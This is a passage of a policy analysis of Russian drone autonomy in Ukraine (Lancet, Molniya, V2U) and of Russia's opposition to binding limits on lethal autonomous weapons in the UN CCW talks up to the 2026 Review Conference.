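Other descriptions from the launch were more cautious. A company representative said the drone could independently detect "the assigned target" (Air Recognition, *Kalashnikov completes kamikaze ZALA drone trials*). If someone has assigned the target, the drone only has to find it again. Dmitriev, by then running Kalashnikov, told Army Recognition (2019) that a television link let an operator control the munition even in the last stage of flight. The accounts therefore differed on whether the drone hunted autonomously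 or was guided by an operator.

The second account has held up better. Rostec announced in 2021 that the Lancet had been tested in Syria, according to *Advanced military technology in Russia* (Bendett, Boulègue and colleagues, 2021), and Russia went on to use it heavily in Ukraine. In a typical attack described by CSIS, a reconnaissance drone sends video to a ground station, where the crew selects a target. The station then passes the coordinates and pictures to the Lancet. One operator said that during the final approach he could switch on a feature called "Ira", which "takes over and does the job". CSIS traced the name to software that ZALA Aero sells for civilian work such as inspecting energy infrastructure.

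This final step is hard to verify from outside. From autumn 2023, videos of Lancet strikes often showed a box around the target and the words "target locked". Software may have been steering the drone, or the box may only have helped the operator see. Breaking Defense reported that in February 2024 the journalist David Hambling noticed the box had disappeared from recent videos, which suggested that the Russians had turned the feature off. Ukrainian specialists who watched footage of a Lancet hitting a naval drone told CSIS that it looked like manual steering.

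Euromaidan Press' *GUR* reports that in March 2026, nearly seven years after the launch, Ukrainian military intelligence said pilots still had to steer the Lancet in real time and Russia was "trying to introduce elements of autonomous guidance". The company's claims to buyers have also become more modest. In 2026, a company representative told Janes that the export system's AI for detecting and tracking objects was in its reconnaissance drone.

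### What Russian drones in Ukraine do by themselves

Remote control is still common, even among expensive drones whose makers talk about AI. Kronshtadt advertised AI assistance for operators of its large Orion drone. Ukrainian specialists who took apart shot-down Orions found no advanced onboard computers that such software would need, and CSIS classifies the Orion as a conventionally piloted aircraft.

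Target lock is the form of autonomy that Russia has spread most widely. The best example is the Molniya, a cheap foam and plywood drone that volunteers and civilian engineers designed in garages. It reached the front in May 2024. Its software can't tell a tank from a lorry, but it doesn't need to because the operator chooses the target. The software then follows the target as a moving, high-contrast shape in the picture.

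CSIS found this software on every mass-produced version. The basic drone initially cost about $300, compared with roughly $50,000 for a Lancet. In September 2025, Russia launched about 2,200 twin-engined Molniya-2s and 400 Lancets.

Weapons that choose their own targets are rarer, and the evidence for them is more contested. The main case is the V2U, a strike drone with a range of 40 to 60 kilometres. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said the drone could search for and select targets by itself (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). Early examples also let an operator take over through a Ukrainian mobile network, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia's AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone*.

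The V2Us that Ukraine recovered in October and November 2025 had no modem or other external communication system, so nobody could have steered them after launch. That makes them better evidence than any brochure. The V2U's Nvidia computer also reportedly ran YOLOv5, a freely available program for recognising objects in images. Together, the missing modem and the software make it likely that the drones chose their own targets, and CSIS also calls this likely. The missing modem alone wouldn't prove it, since a simple missile can also fly to stored coordinates without a link.

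An incident in May 2025 is more dramatic but weaker evidence. Seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting vehicles and people, circled, and then attacked together. CSIS reads this as a group decision by the drones, but V2Us recovered that June and July still had modems, so an operator may have intervened. CSIS acknowledges that the drones' use of wing markings to recognise one another is also an inference.

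The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* judged in mid-2025 that drones with machine learning still needed an operator's guidance and generally some communication. The later V2Us are an exception, at least on communication.

The Molniya, which had previously relied on an operator to lock on to a target, was also changing by 2026. On 6 July a drone with an experimental targeting system killed three civilians near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. The New York Times investigated the case, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) identifies the drone as a Molniya controlled by an Nvidia minicomputer. Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) notes that such computers are available through resale markets. The "fully autonomous" in that title needs qualifying, because operators had sent the drone to the petrol station, where the software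 chose the final target, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

Similar claims exist about the Shahed, the Iranian-designed long-range drone that Russia uses against Ukrainian cities. Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin* reports a Ukrainian general's statement that a new version, the MS001, identifies targets without coordinates. This is weaker evidence than the recovered V2Us because it is one officer's description of a weapon under test.

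### What the forum anticipated and what it missed

Of the weapons shown at the forum, the Lancet was the best indication of what Russia would later use. It debuted at Army-2019, and Russia went on to use hundreds each month, though it did not come with the promised autonomy. Some of the small drones at Army-2022 were also indicative, but by then their makers were responding to the war. Two, for example, were meant to replace the Chinese Mavic quadcopters that soldiers were already using.

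The forum's most ambitious prediction, the drone swarm, has so far failed in the form Kronshtadt advertised. In 2021 the company said its Grom aircraft would command up to ten small, stealthy, jet-powered drones called Molniya, assigning them tasks in flight. These are different from the foam-and-plywood Molniya drones that Russia launches by the thousand. In 2023 Kronshtadt took on a partner to write the swarm software, which suggests its own work had gone badly. CSIS found no evidence that anyone had fielded such a system, and by August 2025 industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy.

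Exhibitors were also slow to see that large numbers of cheap weapons would matter more than sophisticated ones. By February 2022 they had been displaying drones and robots at the forum for years, yet CSIS found that the army entered the full-scale war without a reliable supply of drones or structured training for their pilots, problems that an exhibition stand doesn't reveal. The area for volunteers' inventions at Army-2024 came closest to showing where new weapons were coming from, since the Molniya had grown out of the same volunteer movement.

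Ground robots are also in use, but for humbler work than was promised for the Uran-9. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (April 2026) argued that navigating a battlefield was still very hard for a machine, and that robots were better suited to support work such as evacuating the wounded, which Ukraine uses them for extensively. The capture in the title shows that Anisimov's forecast was too pessimistic, at least for Ukraine. Rostec's Depesha, shown at Army-2024, fits the pattern of humbler work fairly well. It is a small wheeled robot that can carry loads or weapons, or blow itself up. Its operator can control it through a wire, which avoids radio jamming without any AI.

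## Why does Russia oppose binding limits on autonomous weapons at the UN?

Russia argues that existing law already covers autonomous weapons and that each state should decide for itself how to control them. Its diplomats have made this case in Geneva since at least 2018 with little change. In November 2026 they helped block the start of treaty negotiations, and they needed few allies to do so because of the Geneva forum's decision-making rules.

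### How the CCW works

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) dates from 1980 and has 128 member states. It is a framework treaty with five protocols, each with rules for one category of weapon (Løvold, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, 2026). A protocol binds only the states that join it. The one on blinding lasers had 111 parties in May 2026, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

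CCW members began informal talks on autonomous weapons in 2014, and two years later they agreed to set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on LAWS. Both the group and the full membership decide by consensus, so a single state can block a negotiation that the other 127 want. It can also weaken a text without vetoing it, because the others will give up wording to win its agreement.

### "There is no agreed definition"

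In a paper for the expert group, Russia (2018) complained of "speculative discussions divorced from reality". It argued that states could not agree on what LAWS were and that no such weapons were yet in operation. It opposed defining them only by their ability to identify a target and order a strike, because that definition would include highly automated systems already in service. It also wanted to keep drones out of the talks.

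Russia offered its own definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) in 2024. In the unofficial English translation, a LAWS is a "fully autonomous unmanned technical means other than ordnance", meant for "combat and support missions without any involvement of the operator".

The late-2025 version of the V2U loitering munition, for example, had no communication link, so it seems to fit the words "fully autonomous unmanned". But it carries a warhead and destroys itself in the attack, which makes it a munition, so "other than ordnance" seems to exclude it. The 2024 paper doesn't define ordnance, so a Russian lawyer could argue that the V2U is really a drone. However, the Defence Ministry definition quoted in the 2018 paper has "not a munition" where the 2024 paper has "other than ordnance".

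The last phrase is even harder to meet. Somebody prepared the V2U, chose where to send it and launched it, which is at least some involvement. A reusable drone that dropped bombs on targets it selected itself might not count as ordnance, but it would fail this test too. Read literally, the definition covers none of the weapons Russia is known to use in Ukraine, and it is hard to think of any weapon it would cover.

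The expert group has since agreed on a description of LAWS, which is the best reply to Russia's complaint. Its September 2026 report, which Russia did not block, describes them as weapons and components that together can identify, select and engage a target, causing death, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". According to 日本時事新聞, the description excludes attacks in which a person decides on the specific target and the timing. The V2U would probably fit it, but a Lancet steered by its operator would not.

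The agreement is weaker than it looks. Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the word "capable" could cover sensors that merely might feed data to an autonomous weapon. States would have to debate the scope again, but could do so during negotiations.

### "Existing law is enough"

Russia says that international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, already applies fully to lethal autonomous weapons, and it sees no convincing reason to add new rules. IHL requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also requires states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. Russia notes that Article 36 doesn't prescribe a method or oblige states to publish the results. It opposes a common procedure but would accept a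 voluntary exchange of good practice.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) agrees that IHL applies but thinks it needs additions. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) argues that it is hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could be used against people without a significant risk of breaking the law. Wounded and surrendering soldiers would be in danger, as well as civilians. The ICRC therefore wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people.

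It would also restrict other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. It gives the example of a civilian bus that briefly carries soldiers. The bus may be a lawful target during that journey, but an autonomous weapon could strike it after it has gone back to carrying civilians.

The law already forbids attacks on civilians and on soldiers who surrender, as Russia could argue, but a commander who launches a weapon of this kind has to predict what it will recognise later, in a place he can't see. A ban on the weapon would remove the need for that prediction. Article 36 reviews offer outsiders little reassurance because a state can keep them secret, and Russia has no duty to say whether it has reviewed the V2U.

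Russian diplomats also call new limits "premature". In response, ICRC (2026) cites blinding lasers, which states banned before the weapons were in wide use. Russia's argument was stronger in 2018, when it could plausibly say that no lethal autonomous weapons systems existed.

### "Each state decides how to keep control"

Russia does not defend weapons without human control. Its 2024 paper says that a human operator "or the upper-level control system" should be able to intervene and switch off a lethal autonomous weapon system. But the paper leaves the form of control to each state and says that control need not be direct. The methods it accepts include limits on targets, area and duration, which would constrain an attack, but also reliability, testing, trained staff and supervision of the factory.

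In 2025 Russia repeated its list of methods, applying it to all weapons with AI, and cited the Defence Ministry's 2022 concept as part of its national rules. It rejected "meaningful human control", a phrase many treaty supporters use, as unrelated to law and likely to politicise the talks. It also rejected "reliability" as a concept for the talks, although increased reliability is the first method on its own list. Presumably it accepts reliability as an engineering goal but doesn't want other states to be able to hold it to a reliability standard.

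The weakness of this position is that a state could claim to control a weapon because it had tested the weapon well and trained the crew. The V2Us without a communication link seem to fail Russia's own requirement, because no operator could have switched them off in flight. Russia could reply that its definition of LAWS excludes them.

Russia has a reasonable point, though, that one form of control won't suit every weapon. A gun defending a ship against missiles may have to fire faster than a sailor can approve each shot. The September report partly reflects this. It lists human command, limits on targets, time and area, and the ability to stop the weapon where feasible. Much of this resembles Russia's list, so the dispute is now more about whether any of these methods should be compulsory than about the methods themselves.

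### "Autonomy can make weapons more accurate"

Russia says lethal autonomous weapons can outperform a human operator and reduce unintended strikes on civilians. It says they avoid harm caused by the operator's mistakes, his mental or physical state, and his "moral, religious, and ethical attitudes". Avoiding harm from the first two is a plausible benefit, but it is strange to want to remove an operator's moral attitudes, because they may be what stops him from firing at a civilian.

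The 2018 paper supports the claim by comparing guided bombs with unguided ones. Better guidance helps a weapon hit the target a person chose, but that doesn't show that software is good at choosing targets.

In *No New Rules Needed* (Lieber Institute, 2026), Gerald Mako tests the claim against the war in Ukraine and concludes that Russia's use of drones has weakened compliance with the law. Short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025, a 120% increase in casualties over the previous year. He also cites UN reports and Human Rights Watch investigations that describe widespread and systematic attacks on civilians.

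The figures are grim, but they can't show whether software made the average attack more or less dangerous to civilians. People steered many of these drones by video until impact, and the totals don't separate those drones from ones with target lock or include how many drones each side launched. The Zaporizhzhia petrol station strike, in which software chose the final target, is more direct evidence, but it is one case.

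Mako's best example of human control is the drone that an operator steers through a fibre-optic cable. Jamming can't break the connection, so the operator can watch the target and call off the attack at any time. Russia presents this kind of "timely intervention" as a safeguard, but it doesn't protect people the operator means to kill, and Russian forces have used such drones to hunt civilians.

These attacks undermine Russia's assurance that its own methods of control are enough. But a treaty requiring a person to approve every strike would not have prevented them either, since they were already illegal. Human control still has some value, because a person can refuse an order or later stand trial. The ICRC's proposed ban instead addresses the danger that a machine could kill civilians nobody intended to attack.

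### "The CCW is the only suitable forum"

Russia says the expert group keeps a "reasonable balance" between humanitarian concerns and states' defence interests, and that moving the subject elsewhere would be counterproductive. In a 2026 paper on military AI in general, Russia calls the group the "optimal platform" and asks for its work to continue. It is also willing to discuss military AI in the UN Disarmament Commission, which only makes recommendations. It calls the international summits on "responsible" military AI "destructive", arguing that a small circle of states writes standards there and tries to impose them on others.

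Critics reply that Russia prefers the CCW because it has a veto there. Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign for a treaty, describes a way around the veto in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026). Under Article 8 of the convention, a state can propose a new protocol in writing, and the UN must convene a negotiating conference if a majority of members, currently 65 states, agree. By the campaign's count, 130 countries support a binding instrument, and 66 CCW members had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text.

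Russia's better argument is that a treaty without the main military powers would not restrain the weapons that matter most. 日本時事新聞 makes the same point for Japan, which would be accepting limits that its neighbours did not if China, North Korea, Russia and the United States stayed out. Supporters of a treaty can answer that bans on landmines and cluster munitions went ahead without Russia, but those bans have left Russia free to use both weapons.

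Russia has repeatedly been outvoted in the General Assembly, where a majority is enough. It was one of four states to vote against a resolution on LAWS in December 2023, when 152 voted in favour and 11 abstained. A year later it was one of three, with 166 in favour and 15 abstaining. On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on CCW members to start negotiating. Russia, the United States, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against. But these resolutions are not binding and cannot compel the CCW to act.

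### What happened in 2026

The expert group met for the last time under its old mandate from 31 August to 4 September. Its draft report contained several prohibitions, including one on using LAWS whose effects an attacker can't anticipate and limit. That prohibition had broad support, but the group adopted its final report by consensus without it. The ICRC concluded that the states had only restated general principles of IHL.

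In an interview reported by Kommersant on 19 October, Oleg Postnikov, head of the Russian Foreign Ministry's arms control department, rejected efforts by "radically minded states" to ban LAWS immediately. He added that Washington also opposed restrictions. His deputy, Konstantin Vorontsov, was milder on 16 November. According to the state broadcaster RT, he repeated that new limits were premature but hoped for a "balanced" new mandate for the experts.

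The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva the same day, and Russia blocked the agenda in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The conference never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) reports that Russia also demanded restrictions on observers in November 2024, forcing that year's meeting to proceed informally.

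States arrived with very different ideas of what the experts should do next:

| | Text to write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Brazil and five others | Binding protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal in the conference papers | Binding protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
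| Adopted mandate | Instrument of undecided status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the final night. Løvold supports a treaty and relies partly on what delegates told each other in the corridors. By his account, the majority offered one concession after another. At about two in the morning, the text on the screen was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", which left open whether the result would be binding. Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind.

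The Guardian also blamed Russian objections for the collapse, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). The official final document does not name the states that objected.

That document, CCW/CONF.VII/11, tells the experts to write an instrument by consensus "without prejudging its nature". The instrument should set out the IHL principles and requirements that apply to LAWS and how states can implement them. The experts must also consider whether the law needs codifying or developing, and recommend in 2028 whether members should adopt the text as a binding protocol. This is a small step forward, because the previous mandate covered only the "elements" of an instrument. But any recommendation also needs consensus, so Russia can still block one.

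The United States shares responsibility for this result. Before the conference, it argued that a non-binding text would be easier to update and quicker to apply, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Løvold says that American and Russian diplomats both gradually weakened the proposals. The Moscow Times' *U.S. and Russia to Oppose Talks on Limiting Autonomous Weapons* (2026) reports that Israel also opposed binding rules, arguing that existing law is enough, but Løvold doesn't mention Israel in his account of the final night.

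### Why Russia takes this position

The simplest explanation is military advantage. In its papers, Russia consistently protects highly automated systems already in service, and it defines autonomous weapons in a way that excludes the drones it launches at Ukraine. An army that wants its drones to keep working under jamming has an obvious reason to refuse limits on autonomy.

But this explanation is incomplete. Russia is behind the United States and China in AI, so it seems to have a reason to welcome limits on its rivals, though it may doubt that they would accept or obey any. It could also have let other states negotiate a protocol and then declined to join, as it did with the landmine and cluster munition treaties. Its resistance even to the word "negotiate" suggests that it worries a treaty would affect even states that don't join. For example, a ban could put off foreign buyers or make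 Russian weapons look illegitimate.

Some scholars of Russian foreign policy instead emphasise Russia's identity as a great power. They argue that its leaders see it as one of several centres of power, entitled to an equal say in the world's rules. This helps to explain the papers' objection to dividing weapons into "good" and "bad" according to some states' political preferences, and Russia's hostility to summits led by Western states. It also fits Russia's attachment to the CCW, where other states can't outvote it. But a government trying to protect its drones from regulation would use much the same language, so the papers alone aren't enough to show which motive matters more.

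Russia also dislikes new humanitarian limits on weapons in general. In 2014 its chief delegate called concerns about anti-vehicle mines "irrelevant and biased", and in 2017 he dismissed the cluster munitions treaty as "politicized". The quarrel over observers fits this pattern, since it also affected the CCW's other business. Yet Russia accepted the expert group's guiding principles in 2019 and its report in 2026, so it will agree to common language as long as it creates no new obligations.

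Military interest probably explains most of Russia's opposition. The United States and Israel also develop advanced weapons and reject binding rules with similar arguments, though neither shares Russia's grievance about Western dominance. Identity and habit are more useful for explaining how Russia behaves in Geneva, including its readiness to hold up a whole conference over who may attend.
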